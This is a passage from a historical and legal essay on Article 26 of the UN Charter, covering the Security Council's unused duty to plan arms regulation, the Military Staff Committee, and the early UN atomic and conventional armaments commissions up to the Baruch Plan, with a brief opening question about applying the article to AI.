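# Article 26 of the UN Charter: the Security Council's unused duty to plan the regulation of armaments, and whether it could reach AI

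## What Article 26 says and how it was drafted, 1919 to 1945

Article 26 of the UN Charter makes the Security Council responsible for drawing up plans for a system to regulate armaments and submitting them to UN member states. The Council worked on these plans for a few years after the Second World War but failed, and it has never produced such a system. PeaceLink's essay *Article 26* describes the task as one the Council "has neglected entirely", which overlooks the work of the 1940s but is about right for most of the time since. Interest in the article has occasionally revived. *Disarmament in the Security Council*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, records that Costa Rica convened a Council debate on it in November 2008, and the Global Governance Forum (2024) described experts asking again whether governments could put it into effect, or at least pursue its intent. The Council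 has also debated artificial intelligence since 2023, so its duty under Article 26 might now be applied to AI that armed forces use, and perhaps to the most capable civilian models.

### The text, clause by clause

Article 26 is a single sentence of just under seventy words, and most of the later arguments about it depend on how a particular phrase is read.

Article 26 opens with a purpose it shares with much of the Charter, "to promote the establishment and maintenance of international peace and security". It adds a condition of its own, "with the least diversion for armaments of the world's human and economic resources". The drafters' concern was economic, since weapons use up money, materials and people that could be doing something else, and they wanted peace with as little of this as possible. Herbert Wright, in *The Dumbarton Oaks Proposals and the League of Nations Covenant* (1945),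 a comparison that the US Senate printed that March, thought that the phrase implied disarmament and an end to conscription, unless it was "mere lip service". That is a lot to draw from an opening clause. "Least" has no number attached to it, and in a dangerous enough world the least diversion compatible with peace could be enormous. Still, diplomats have gone on using the phrase longer than the rest of the sentence. The preamble of the Arms Trade Treaty, as Schlager Group's *UN Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) reproduces it, recalls Article 26 for the "least diversion" and leaves out the Council's duty to plan.

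Under Article 26, the Security Council "shall be responsible for formulating" the plans. "Shall" makes this an obligation, whereas other parts of the Charter use "may". But the article sets no deadline and no consequence if the Council fails to act. The Military Staff Committee, which consists of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, gives "assistance", but the wording gives it no vote on the plans.

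Article 26 requires the Council to submit "plans" to "the Members of the United Nations", meaning the individual states. The drafters could have had the plans sent to the General Assembly, which receives the Council's annual reports under Article 24, but they chose the governments instead. Wright, working from the 1944 draft, reasonably concluded that each member would still have to accept or reject a plan for itself, and cited Senator Warren Austin, who had taken part in the State Department's earlier consultations, as reading it the same way. It is disputed whether the Council could make a plan binding by some other route.

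The plans are "for the establishment of a system for the regulation of armaments". Regulation means rules on the kinds, numbers, production or transfer of weapons, and it need not abolish any of them. Disarmament means reducing or eliminating weapons. The drafters knew the difference, since Articles 11 and 47 name both, and Article 47 describes disarmament only as "possible". Article 26 mentions only regulation. The UN's own history of the subject blurs this distinction a little. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Introduction* (1970) says that the founders gave the organisation responsibilities "in connexion with disarmament". The Charter does not define "armaments".

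### The articles around it

Article 26 is in Chapter V of the Charter, which sets up the Council, and it depends on other articles in that chapter. In Article 24, the members give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. The same article places the Council's "specific powers" in Chapters VI, VII, VIII and XII. That list omits Chapter V, so the planning duty has no specific power named alongside it. In Article 25, the members promise to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Article 29 lets the Council create subsidiary organs, so it can hand the drafting of a plan to a commission.

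Article 11 allows the General Assembly to consider general principles of cooperation for peace, including "the principles governing disarmament and the regulation of armaments", as NTI's *United Nations General Assembly* summarises it. The Assembly may make recommendations on these principles to the members or to the Council. Originally, then, the Assembly was responsible for principles and the Council for plans. Any question that requires action must go to the Council.

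It is harder to say which voting rule applies to an armaments plan. Under Article 27, a procedural decision needs a fixed number of votes from any members of the Council, seven out of eleven in 1945 and nine out of fifteen since an amendment took effect in 1965. Any other decision needs the same number, but each of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. The four governments that sponsored the San Francisco conference came closest to an answer in a joint statement of 7 June 1945, printed in full in *Origin and Evolution*, the drafting chapter of the United Nations' first yearbook. They classed decisions as procedural if they involve no "direct measures" over disputes, threats or aggression, and gave as one example the creation of whatever bodies the Council thinks it needs.

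Taken literally, that might cover drafting a plan, since a plan on paper is not a measure against anybody. But under the same statement, the permanent members can also veto the decision on whether a disputed matter is procedural, which makes the point nearly worthless. The conference never formally accepted the statement as the official interpretation of Article 27, but a permanent member that dislikes a plan would have every reason to rely on it anyway.

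Chapter VII sets out the Council's coercive powers. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and then makes recommendations or decides on measures. Article 40 lets it call for provisional steps in the meantime. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications, and Article 42 covers force by air, sea or land. Under Article 43, members undertake to supply troops and facilities for that force through special agreements with the Council. Article 47 creates the Military Staff Committee to advise the Council. The United Nations' *The Security Council*, another chapter of the same yearbook, lists the subjects of the Committee's advice in the Charter's order: the Council's military requirements, the employment and command of forces, the regulation of armaments, and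 possible disarmament.

The difference between a recommendation and a decision matters more for Article 26 than for most of the Charter. States are free to reject a recommendation. At San Francisco, the committee on peaceful settlement of disputes recorded its understanding that terms of settlement recommended by the Council "possessed no obligatory effect for the parties". But if the Council decides under Article 41 that all members must stop trading with a country, a government that goes on trading breaks the Charter, because members agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. An Article 26 plan does not clearly fit either category. The Council "submits" it, and nothing in the article obliges anyone to adopt it, so on a plain reading it is a proposal.

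### Article 8 of the League Covenant

The idea that a small council should write arms plans for other states comes from the Covenant of the League of Nations, the 1919 treaty that founded the UN's predecessor. Article 8 of the Covenant states that peace "requires the reduction of national armaments to the lowest point consistent with national safety". The League Council had to formulate plans for that reduction, taking account of each state's geography and circumstances, "for the consideration and action of the several Governments". Governments could refuse a plan, but once they had adopted it, they could not exceed its limits without the League Council's agreement. The plans were subject to revision at least every ten years.

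No such plan ever took effect. A preparatory commission spent the later 1920s on a draft convention, and a world disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. The delegates had figures to work from. The first volume of papers from the League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932) lists among the League's publications a 474-page yearbook of national armaments and a 430-page yearbook on the arms trade. Germany walked out in October 1933. By the summer of 1934 the delegates were still negotiating who might make and sell weapons, but no longer seriously negotiating how many each country might keep, which was the whole subject of Article 8. A League committee on the manufacture of and trade in arms adopted a set of draft articles on 2 July, and the conference papers also contain an American draft on the same subject that included a Permanent Disarmament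 Commission.

A 1951 U.S. State Department paper attributed the failure largely to nations' feeling that they "must have security before they could limit armaments". The U.S. government had its own reasons for saying so in the middle of the Korean War, but the explanation is plausible. Article 8 had partly reflected the same idea in 1919, since it made "national safety" the measure of how low armaments could go and each government judged its own safety.

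Article 8 also gave Germany part of its argument for repudiating the arms limits in the Treaty of Versailles. Germany argued that the victors had bound themselves to reduce their own forces, had failed to do so for nearly fifteen years, and had thereby released Germany from its own obligations. Wright presumed that the drafters of 1944 meant their new military machinery partly to prevent anyone from using that excuse again. The wording of Article 26 does this more simply, whether or not anyone planned it, because the members promise nothing in it that they could be accused of breaking.

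### From the Atlantic Charter to Dumbarton Oaks

The wartime Allies returned to the subject of armaments, in vaguer terms. In the Atlantic Charter of 14 August 1941, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill called for disarming aggressor nations until a permanent system of general security existed, and promised to encourage measures that would lighten "the crushing burden of armaments" for peace-loving nations. The plan was already to disarm the aggressors at once and give the other nations some relief at an unstated later date.

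The economic phrase in Article 26 comes almost word for word from the Moscow Declaration of 30 October 1943, which the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers and the Chinese ambassador signed. They wrote of maintaining peace "with the least diversion of the world's human and economic resources for armaments". In their seventh and last point, they promised to confer with each other and with other governments to bring about "a practicable general agreement" on regulating armaments after the war. At that stage, governments were to negotiate regulation among themselves, and nobody had yet given a council the job of drafting it.

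That happened at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington where the same four powers drafted the outline of the new organisation between 21 August and 7 October 1944. They met in two rounds because the Soviet Union, still neutral towards Japan, did not meet with China. The resulting proposals, available in full as Teaching American History's *Dumbarton Oaks* (1944), contain nearly all of Article 26 as the fifth paragraph on the Council's functions. Forethought's *Research note on the UN Charter* describes the proposals as "effectively the first draft" of the Charter, which may understate how close this provision already was to its final form. The table compares the three versions.

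| | League Covenant, Articles 8 and 9 (1919) | Dumbarton Oaks proposals (1944) | UN Charter, Article 26 (1945) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Reduction to the lowest point consistent with national safety | Peace with the least diversion of resources for armaments | The same |
| Who drafts | League Council | Security Council | Security Council |
| Who helps | A permanent advisory commission | Military Staff Committee | Military Staff Committee |
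| What they draft | Plans for reduction | Plans for a system of regulation | Plans for a system of regulation |
| Who receives it | The several governments | Members of the organisation | Members of the United Nations |
| After acceptance | Limits hold unless the League Council agrees; revision at least every ten years | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

Wright thought the 1944 proposals went "a step farther" than the Covenant because they specified that the Military Staff Committee would help. He had a point about the machinery, since the great powers' chiefs of staff carry more weight than an advisory commission. But the proposals were weaker in substance, because they replaced reduction of armaments with regulation and dropped the rule that held governments to limits they had accepted.

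The Security Council did have one advantage over the League Council, in that it could act without unanimity. The League Council could take substantive decisions only by unanimous vote, with an exception for parties to certain disputes. The Security Council needed seven votes out of eleven, including those of all the permanent members. When smaller states complained about the veto at San Francisco, the sponsors stressed this difference and presented the veto as a narrower version of a right that every member of the League Council had held. The change made an armaments plan easier to adopt, but the states with the most weapons could still veto it.

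### San Francisco

Fifty governments negotiated the Charter at San Francisco between 25 April and 26 June 1945. They argued over the veto and the powers of the Assembly, but hardly at all over Article 26. In the official index to the conference records (United Nations, 1955), which traces each article through the committees, Article 26 takes up one page. The index lists two governments, Mexico and Uruguay, as having submitted amendments or comments on the Dumbarton Oaks wording. For the two paragraphs of Article 27 that contain the veto, it lists twenty-three governments and a joint text from the sponsors.

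The index lists Mexico's suggestions under two headings, the reduction of armaments and their regulation. The final text includes only regulation. Uruguay proposed an amendment on the production of armaments by governments. Committee III/1, which handled the Council's structure and procedure, adopted the article on 25 May, and the only speech the index lists on the article at its adoption is Uruguay's. Arms manufacture had been among the last subjects still under discussion at Geneva eleven years earlier. It got no further this time, and the final article does not address who may make weapons.

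Earlier in the same meeting, the committee, including Belgium, Australia, Canada, Britain and the Soviet Union, had argued about Article 25 and how far the duty to carry out decisions reached. The adoption of Articles 25 and 26 appears on the same page of the printed record. So the delegates went straight from a dispute about what a binding decision was to armaments plans, and there is no sign in the index that anyone asked whether such a plan would be a binding decision.

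A Coordination Committee, responsible for making the various committees' texts consistent, then reviewed Article 26 on 1 and 4 June. Committee III/1 approved a revised text on 14 June, followed by the commission above it on 20 June and the full conference on 25 June, the day before the signing. Very little changed. "Should have the responsibility" became "shall be responsible", as the proposal became law, and the words "for armaments" moved earlier in the sentence. One other change slightly affected the meaning. The Dumbarton Oaks text put "for submission" at the end, after the system of regulation, so a reader might think the members were to receive a finished system. The Charter's wording makes clear that they receive plans for one.

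Delegates did give reasons for some neighbouring choices. The Philippines, seconded by Mexico, proposed that the Military Staff Committee include the chiefs of staff of every UN member. According to the United Nations yearbook, the amendment failed because the Committee had to be small enough to make decisions, and because any country whose forces the Council used could expect to be consulted anyway. Canada won a provision, which became Article 44, that lets a state outside the Council take part in decisions about the use of its own troops. The Dutch delegate summed up the principle as "no military action without representation". No state outside the Council gained a comparable role in drafting armaments plans. Smaller states receive the plans and can decline them.

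The sponsors also defended the veto, arguing mainly that the permanent members could not be expected to take on the duty of acting to keep the peace because of a decision they had not agreed to. This argument applies poorly to armaments plans, which every government is free to reject and which could not commit any of them to a war. Australia raised a similar objection over the peaceful settlement of disputes, where it wanted any seven votes to be enough, but its amendment failed. After that, there was little prospect of a separate voting rule for armaments.

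Article 26 probably drew little debate because it bound nobody, so small states had little reason to fear it and great powers had little need to defend it. The debates therefore don't help later interpreters establish whether the founders meant a plan to be binding or which weapons they had in mind. Only one delegation spoke, and it addressed a different matter.

### Security first, and a text older than the bomb

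The Covenant treated arms reduction as something that peace requires. Under the Charter, the Council secures the peace, and a working security system then allows states to devote fewer resources to armaments. The obvious reason for the change is the experience of the 1930s. Governments that did not trust the League to protect them were unwilling to disarm on its recommendation, and the powers at Dumbarton Oaks were at war with states that had rearmed while others discussed disarmament.

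The new organisation also needed its members to stay armed. The Council was to have no army of its own and would borrow its members' forces under agreements fixing, in the Teaching American History text, "the numbers and types of forces". The drafters even wanted national air force contingents "immediately available" for urgent action. The Council could hardly begin by disarming the members it relied on for enforcement, and nobody could set a sensible ceiling on armaments before knowing what it would need to borrow. The same chiefs of staff were to advise on both the borrowed forces and the regulation of armaments. It is reasonable to infer that this is also why the drafters preferred the word "regulation", which allows for the great powers deliberately staying heavily armed to police the rest.

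The scheme had an evident weakness. Arms regulation had to wait until five governments agreed on collective force, and their chiefs of staff would soon be planning against one another.

Article 26 also rested on an idea of armaments that would soon be out of date. Officers in 1944 thought of divisions, warships and aircraft, which a staff committee could count and compare. The American and British governments had kept their atomic project secret, so the delegates who adopted Article 26 in committee on 25 May 1945 could not take it into account. President Harry Truman had received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April, the day the conference opened, when the wording was already more than six months old. The United States first tested the bomb on 16 July, twenty days after the Charter was signed, and bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Because "armaments" has no definition, the text did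 not exclude the new weapon, but it made no provision for a weapon whose raw material also had civilian uses. Governments did not leave the matter to the Council's planning duty. On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission, which was to take directions from the Council on questions of security.

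## The Military Staff Committee, from 1946 to today

Article 26 names one body to help the Council with its plans, the Military Staff Committee. Officers from the five permanent members first met under that name in London on 3 February 1946, four months before the Atomic Energy Commission first met, and their successors still meet about every two weeks. The committee has produced one substantial document in eighty years, an April 1947 report about troops, and seems to have produced nothing on the regulation of armaments.

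### What the committee was meant to do

The Charter's drafters wanted something close to a general staff for a UN army. The committee would help the Council plan the use of the troops that members promised under Article 43. Once the troops were in action, it would be responsible for their "strategic direction", while national officers kept command of each contingent.

In practice the chiefs of staff send representatives to the committee, and other countries take part when it invites them. Britain had assigned 17 officers to it by February 1947, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 17 February 1947 vol 433 cc128-9W* (1947). The minister also read out the committee's draft statute, which the Council had not yet approved. The fourth of the seven functions it listed was to advise and assist the Council on "all questions relating to the regulation of armaments and possible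 disarmament".

On 16 February 1946 the Council told the committee to start with the question of troops, by examining Article 43 from a military point of view. The committee decided that it needed agreed principles before it could draft any agreements, and it set up a sub-committee to write the principles. The work went slowly, and in a Council debate early in 1947 one member complained that the committee had made no progress until September 1946 and that its progress since then was "hardly perceptible". On 13 February 1947 the Council gave the committee a deadline of 30 April.

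### The report of 30 April 1947

The committee met the deadline. Its report contains 41 articles on how members should raise, station, supply and command forces for the Council. The five delegations agreed on 25 of them and disagreed on 16. The United Nations reprinted the full report in its first yearbook. The report's Article 26 is about bases and is unrelated to Article 26 of the Charter.

The agreed articles describe a modest force. Members would supply the best trained and equipped units from their ordinary armed forces, and the permanent members would provide most of the force at first. Only the Council could send it into action. The delegations expected the "moral weight" behind a Council decision to affect how many troops the Council needed, and they limited the total to what prompt action would require. The French delegation added that the principles implied that the five permanent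 members would have to agree unanimously to use the force, so nobody was planning to use it against one of them.

On 11 of the 16 disputed articles, the Soviet Union stood alone against the other four delegations. The split was different on the other five. China and France wanted governments to be able to take back their promised troops in a national emergency, such as a flood or an attempted coup. Britain and the United States objected that "national emergency" was too hard to define. The Soviet Union objected that the Charter does not mention emergencies and that the idea might distort the Charter's article on self-defence. Britain and France wanted a "supreme" commander, while the others preferred an "overall" one. The officers could probably have settled disagreements like these, but those between the Soviet Union and the other four were harder to resolve.

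The permanent members disagreed mainly over what each should contribute. The Soviet delegation proposed a "principle of equality", under which all five would supply land, sea and air forces of the same strength and composition, though any of them could ask the Council for an exception. The other four proposed "comparable" contributions, of roughly similar overall weight but with a different mix of services from each country.

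The United States objected that the Soviet rule would limit every part of the force to what the weakest contributor could provide. If one of the five could spare only a few bombers, the others could each offer only a few. Britain and the United States also pointed out that the Soviet text already allowed exceptions, and the Americans expected these to become the rule. The French delegation called identical contributions "Utopian". The Soviet Union replied that the force would be small enough for all five to match one another. It added that under the other proposal some countries would supply mainly aircraft, some mainly ships and some mainly soldiers, which would give certain states an advantage.

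Comparable contributions made much more military sense, but the Soviet worry was reasonable. The United States had by far the strongest navy and long-range air force, so a UN force built on each country's strengths would have depended on American ships and bombers. Moscow could veto sending a force somewhere it disliked, but it would have had much less control over what the force did after it arrived.

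The dispute over withdrawal came from a similar concern. The Soviet delegation wanted the troops back in their own countries within 30 to 90 days of finishing their task, unless the Council decided otherwise. The other four wanted them to withdraw "as soon as possible", on a date set by the Council, and only to the locations specified in the special agreements. The difference mattered because of the veto. Under the Soviet text, troops could stay past the deadline only if the Council agreed, so any permanent member could veto an extension. Under the other text, the Council had to agree on a date for leaving, so a permanent member that wanted its troops to stay could veto any proposed date.

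The delegations split three ways on bases. China, Britain and the United States wanted each member to give the Council a general guarantee that it could use whatever bases were available. France wanted each agreement to list particular bases, so that governments would know which ones to maintain. The Soviet Union wanted no mention of bases, because Article 43 of the Charter refers to "assistance and facilities" but not to bases. Britain answered that a force without assured bases could not act effectively.

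The Committee's members also disagreed about where to station the troops until the Council needed them. The Soviet delegation wanted them kept on their own national territory, except for forces in former enemy states, which included the Soviet troops in Germany. It argued that foreign troops made countries anxious about their independence. The United States rejected any restriction on its legal right to station forces abroad.

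### The Council's debate and the end of the work

The Council took up the report on 4 June 1947, and mistrust was evident even in the discussion of the agenda. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Meeting* (1947), the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, asked why the agenda listed an American letter about Article 43 separately from the committee's report on Article 43. The American delegate, Herschel Johnson, had to assure him that there was "no hidden purpose".

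The Council began with the agreed articles. The United Nations' *Article 43*, a review of how the Council has applied that provision, gives the dates. The Council adopted four articles without discussion on 18 June, another 19 on 20 June, and the last two, after amending them, on 24 June. These adoptions were provisional until it could decide on the report as a whole. It then turned to the disputed articles but could not agree on the principle for the permanent members' contributions. It adjourned on 15 July and never discussed the rest.

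During the debate, the Council had asked the committee how large a force it had in mind. The delegations' provisional estimates differed widely. The United States proposed 20 divisions, 3,800 aircraft and a fleet that included six aircraft carriers. The Soviet Union proposed 12 divisions and 1,200 aircraft, with no carriers. Britain's figures for troops and aircraft were closer to the Soviet ones than to the American ones, so the disagreement over size was not simply between East and West. Even the smaller estimates described a substantial army, though one far smaller than the forces that had fought the war.

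All five delegations had submitted estimates by 31 July 1947, and a sub-committee spent the autumn trying to reconcile them. It reported on 23 December, and the full committee studied the report for another six months. The UN Military Staff Committee's *Letter dated 2 July 1948 from the Chairman of the Military Staff* (1948) ended the effort. Lieutenant-General Vasiliev, the committee's Soviet chairman, told the Council that the committee could not make further progress towards the special agreements until the Council settled the disputed principles. The Council had stopped discussing them almost a year earlier, and the Berlin blockade had begun the week before he wrote.

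No country has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement. The Council removed the item from the list of matters before it in 1997, according to the United Nations' review of Council practice from 1985 to 1999.

### The armaments work that never began

The Council's early instructions to the committee, in 1946 and 1947, both concerned troops. In the same resolution that set the April 1947 deadline, the Council asked a new Commission for Conventional Armaments, on which every Council member had a seat, to make proposals on armaments. The commission could propose studies for the committee to carry out (UN Security Council, 1947), but there is no sign that the committee ever carried one out.

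Accounts of the officers' work fit with this. The yearbook covers the committee's work up to its 1947 report and describes only work on the forces. According to Vasiliev's letter, the committee spent the following year mainly on the size and composition of the same forces. The officers may have discussed weapons limits in private without leaving a record, but a study for the Council would have been harder to miss.

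The 1947 report mentions disarmament only in passing, and none of these passages would have limited any country's weapons. One agreed article provides that nobody should urge a country to enlarge its armed forces in order to contribute to the Council's. China argued that if governments could use the troops they had promised the Council in emergencies, some might keep smaller armies in peacetime, which would suit "the universally desired ideal of world disarmament". France accepted a small UN force partly because it expected disarmament to make that force relatively stronger.

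The committee probably never reached the regulation of armaments because the Charter put security first. The General Assembly followed the same order in December 1946, when it used a resolution on reducing armaments to urge the Council to speed up the creation of its forces. The negotiations over those forces also suggest how talks on an armaments plan would have gone. The same five governments would have been comparing the same divisions, ships and aircraft to decide how many to keep, which is a more serious matter than how many to lend.

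### Meetings every fortnight

The committee carried on after 1948 because the Charter requires it to exist and its rules require it to meet. Its draft rules of procedure from 1946, which it still follows, allow no more than fourteen days between meetings. That comes to at least 26 meetings a year, according to the committee's *Programme of Meetings for 2025*.

For a long time there was little else to report. In 1994 Australia complained in the General Assembly that the Council's annual report described the committee in exactly the same words as the year before. According to both reports, the committee had held 26 meetings and "remained prepared to carry out the functions assigned to it".

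The Council came closest to using the Military Staff Committee in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In resolution 665, it asked the countries enforcing sanctions at sea to coordinate through the committee's mechanisms "as appropriate". Three months later, resolution 678 authorised force against Iraq without mentioning the committee, and a coalition under American command fought the war.

The meetings now deal mostly with peacekeeping. In the first two months of 2025, the members heard about a field visit to Ethiopia and Somalia, discussed the UN force in Lebanon, planned another trip, and held sessions on military personnel and the peacekeeping budget. The committee's *Letter dated 17 December 2024 from the Chair of the United Nations* (UN Military Staff Committee, 2024) enclosed its report for that year. The document has 24 pages, 21 of them annexes, which include lists of meetings,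 representatives and chairs. In the main text, the committee described a conference with its African Union counterpart on carrying out resolution 2719, which concerns UN funding for African-led peace operations. The two committees agreed on a joint statement and sent it to the UN Security Council and the African Union's Peace and Security Council.

The committee is now more active than it used to be. In a 2024 Just Security article, the think tank Security Council Report described it as dormant for most of its life but pointed to several steps since 2023 to revitalise its work. The subjects on its programme have little to do with regulating armaments. They also differ somewhat from the role Article 47 gave the committee over UN forces, because peacekeepers serve under commanders who answer to the Secretary-General.

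### Proposals to revive it or abolish it

Governments have been asking the Council to use the committee since 1950. That November, during the Korean War, the General Assembly recommended that the Council work out how to apply Article 43 and get the committee functioning effectively. The Council did not consider the recommendation.

The end of the Cold War brought a second round of proposals. In his 1992 report *An Agenda for Peace*, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali argued that the old obstacles should no longer block Article 43 agreements and that the Council should start negotiating them with the committee's support. He did not want the committee to plan or conduct peacekeeping, which is now the main subject of its meetings. The Assembly's peacekeeping committee endorsed the idea of negotiations, but no agreements followed. Russia went further than Boutros-Ghali, suggesting in a reply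 to the Secretariat that the main troop-contributing countries be brought into the committee, which could then take general command of operations under the Council's direction.

Russia raised the subject again at the Millennium Summit in September 2000, proposing to activate the committee and open it to all 15 members of the Council. The Charter would have allowed a version of this without an amendment, since Article 47 lets the committee invite other countries when its work requires them. The elected members would have taken part only by invitation, and the five permanent members would have kept control. The proposal did not change the committee's formal membership or give it any command, but officers from elected members have since attended some of its meetings informally.

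In December 2004, a panel of senior figures reviewing the UN's security system for Secretary-General Kofi Annan instead advised deleting Article 47 from the Charter, along with every mention of the committee in Articles 26, 45 and 46. It said the role the drafters had imagined for the five chiefs of staff was no longer appropriate. Annan repeated the advice in his own reform proposals the following March. Neither he nor the panel proposed deleting the rest of Article 26. If governments had accepted the amendment, the Council would still have had to formulate plans for regulating armaments, but it could have chosen its advisers freely.

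The World Summit of September 2005 did not adopt the advice. The leaders resolved to remove some other obsolete parts of the Charter, such as the references to "enemy States", but they only asked the Security Council to consider the committee's "composition, mandate and working methods". The request led to no change in the committee's mandate.

Abolishing the committee would require a Charter amendment, which needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members. Russia, the committee's most persistent supporter, could therefore have stopped the amendment by declining to ratify it. Other governments have no strong reason to push for abolition, because the committee costs little and binds nobody. So the reference to its assistance remains in Article 26. Whether a plan would be valid without that assistance is a separate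 legal question.

### What its officers could offer now

The best evidence of what the committee can do today is its two written assessments of African peacekeeping operations, which Sievers and Daws (2015) describe in *Assessments prepared by the MSC on specific peacekeeping operations*.

In 2012 the African Union wanted to enlarge its force in Somalia from 12,000 to 17,731 troops and extend it beyond the capital. The five permanent members asked the committee whether the plan would work. A working group examined the plan's aims and assumptions, the threat, the number of troops needed and the UN support they would have. On 17 February the committee concluded that the plan was feasible, but warned that a later phase of counterinsurgency could put the plan's final objective at risk. Five days later the Council approved the larger force in a resolution that also addressed several points in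 the committee's paper. Sievers and Daws do not show that the paper changed anyone's vote, and the permanent members may well have already been inclined to approve the force. Still, the committee gave military advice on a specific question in time for the decision.

The 2014 assessment began with the UN force in the Central African Republic and became a critique of UN peacekeeping in general. The officers found the planning system inflexible, the recruitment of troops too slow for a crisis and the supply system unresponsive to commanders. They recommended that the Secretariat plan in advance for likely missions and hold a yearly conference to identify countries willing to send troops. They also suggested that their memorandum might in future serve as military advice to the Council, which was a small innovation because the Charter sets out no formal procedure for the committee to report to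 the Council.

Some of this experience would be useful for an armaments plan. Officers who can judge whether 17,731 troops are enough for Somalia could also judge whether a proposed limit would leave a country able to defend itself, or what transport and protection inspectors would need. There is much less evidence that they could draft the limits. Counting weapons, detecting hidden production and defining a prohibited technology require different skills, which the committee has no record of using. It could bring in specialists from the five countries' defence ministries and invite other governments with the necessary expertise.

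Making the advice independent would be harder. In Somalia, the five governments wanted an answer and had no weapons of their own at stake. On armaments, the officers would advise on limits to the forces of the governments that employ them.

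## The two UN commissions on armaments, 1946 to 1952

While the Military Staff Committee argued about troops, two other bodies worked on armaments. The Atomic Energy Commission covered the atomic bomb and other weapons of mass destruction from 1946, and the Commission for Conventional Armaments covered all other weapons from 1947. Together they came closer to an Article 26 plan than anyone has since. Their majorities agreed on a scheme for controlling atomic energy and a method for counting the world's soldiers and weapons, but the Soviet Union vetoed both in the Security Council.

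### How the Assembly and the Council divided the work

The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow in December 1945 to propose an atomic commission. On 24 January 1946, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946). Of the 51 UN members, 47 voted for it and none voted against.

The UN General Assembly asked the commission for proposals on four subjects: exchanging basic scientific information, limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic and other "major weapons adaptable to mass destruction", and establishing safeguards such as inspection. The work was to proceed in stages, and success at each stage was supposed to create the confidence needed for the next. The Assembly's resolution did not specify which stage came first, and the commission argued about that for most of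 its existence.

The Atomic Energy Commission had the same members as the Council, plus Canada, which had taken part in the wartime atomic project. It reported to the Council and followed the Council's directions on security. The Council could approve the commission's rules of procedure as a procedural matter, so no permanent member could veto them. Permanent members could still veto any Council decision to act on the commission's proposals.

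The Assembly turned to armaments in general at the end of 1946, after a Soviet proposal. *Principles Governing the General Regulation and Reduction of Armaments* (UN General Assembly, 1946), the committee report containing the eventual text, records the negotiation. Australia, Canada, France and the United States offered amendments or rival drafts. On 4 December the Soviet delegation agreed to work from the American draft. A sub-committee of twenty states produced a compromise, which the full committee adopted by acclamation on 13 December. The Assembly passed it the next day as resolution 41 (I).

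In that resolution, the Assembly recommended that the Council promptly formulate "practical measures" for regulating and reducing armaments. Security Council Report's *A/RES/41 (I)* describes this as in effect reiterating the Council's duties under the Charter. That is mostly right, but the Assembly also added some details that Article 26 leaves open. The Secretary-General would submit the Council's plans to the members at a special session of the Assembly. The Assembly would approve treaties, and states would then ratify them, in accordance with Article 26. On this reading, a plan binds only the states that ratify it. Every government accepted the wording eighteen months after San Francisco, so it is better evidence of what they thought Article 26 meant than the drafting record, which contains almost nothing on the question.

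Other parts of the resolution concealed disagreement over whether the veto would apply to arms control. The Assembly wanted an international system of control "within the framework of the Security Council", which the Soviet Union could take to mean that it would. But the Assembly also wanted the system's special organs to draw their powers from the treaties that created them, so Western governments could conclude that the veto would not apply.

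The Council accepted the recommendation in January 1947 and spent the next month discussing how to organise the work. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1947), the Australian delegate, Paul Hasluck, reported that private talks had reduced five competing drafts to one, with a single point still in dispute. He also observed that all the members recognised an obligation under the Charter to formulate plans for disarmament, and none of them seems to have treated Article 26 as optional at that time.

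The remaining dispute was about atomic weapons. The United States wanted the Council to bar the new commission from matters within the Atomic Energy Commission's remit, while the Soviet Union thought the new commission would need to consider some of them. Brazil's delegate, Oswaldo Aranha, supported the Americans. He argued that the atomic commission had already reached conclusions and that a second body working on the same subject would undo them. Hasluck called the question "purely mechanical".

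Assigning atomic and conventional weapons to separate commissions was probably the Council's most important choice on armaments. The United States had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had by most estimates the largest army. A single commission could have tried to trade limits on one for limits on the other. It would also have let the Soviet Union reopen the atomic plan it had just failed to stop in the first commission. The American wording protected that plan but left each commission able to discuss only half of the military balance.

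The Security Council adopted the American wording on 13 February 1947 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining. Resolution 18, cited as *Resolution of 13 February 1947* (1947), set up the Commission for Conventional Armaments and gave it three months to propose measures for the general regulation and reduction of armaments and armed forces, with "practical and effective safeguards".

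### The Baruch Plan

The American plan for atomic energy came from a March 1946 report by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal. The consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspection alone could work. Plants that make fuel for electricity use much of the same material and equipment as plants that make it for bombs, so an inspector in a national plant would have to guess the owner's intentions. The consultants proposed reserving dangerous activities, such as mining uranium and making plutonium, for an international authority. A government that did either would then be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it gave.

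President Truman's delegate, the 75-year-old financier Bernard Baruch, presented a revised version at the Atomic Energy Commission's first meeting on 14 June 1946. He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority, which would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with the mines. Governments and companies could keep the less dangerous activities, which the Authority would license and inspect. It would also do its own research into atomic explosives, so that its staff would know at least as much as anyone trying to evade them.

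The system would come into force in stages, for which Baruch set no dates. The authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium and would later take over mines and plants. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working and governments had agreed on punishments for breaking them. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the authority everything it knew about producing them.

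Baruch added penalties to the plan himself, which Acheson thought unwise. He wanted immediate and certain punishment for offences that included holding a bomb illegally, separating material for one, and seizing one of the authority's plants. No permanent member would have been able to veto a penalty. He said he wanted to set the veto aside only for atomic weapons, but the Soviet Union had accepted the Charter largely because of the veto, and his proposal was the first big test of that veto.

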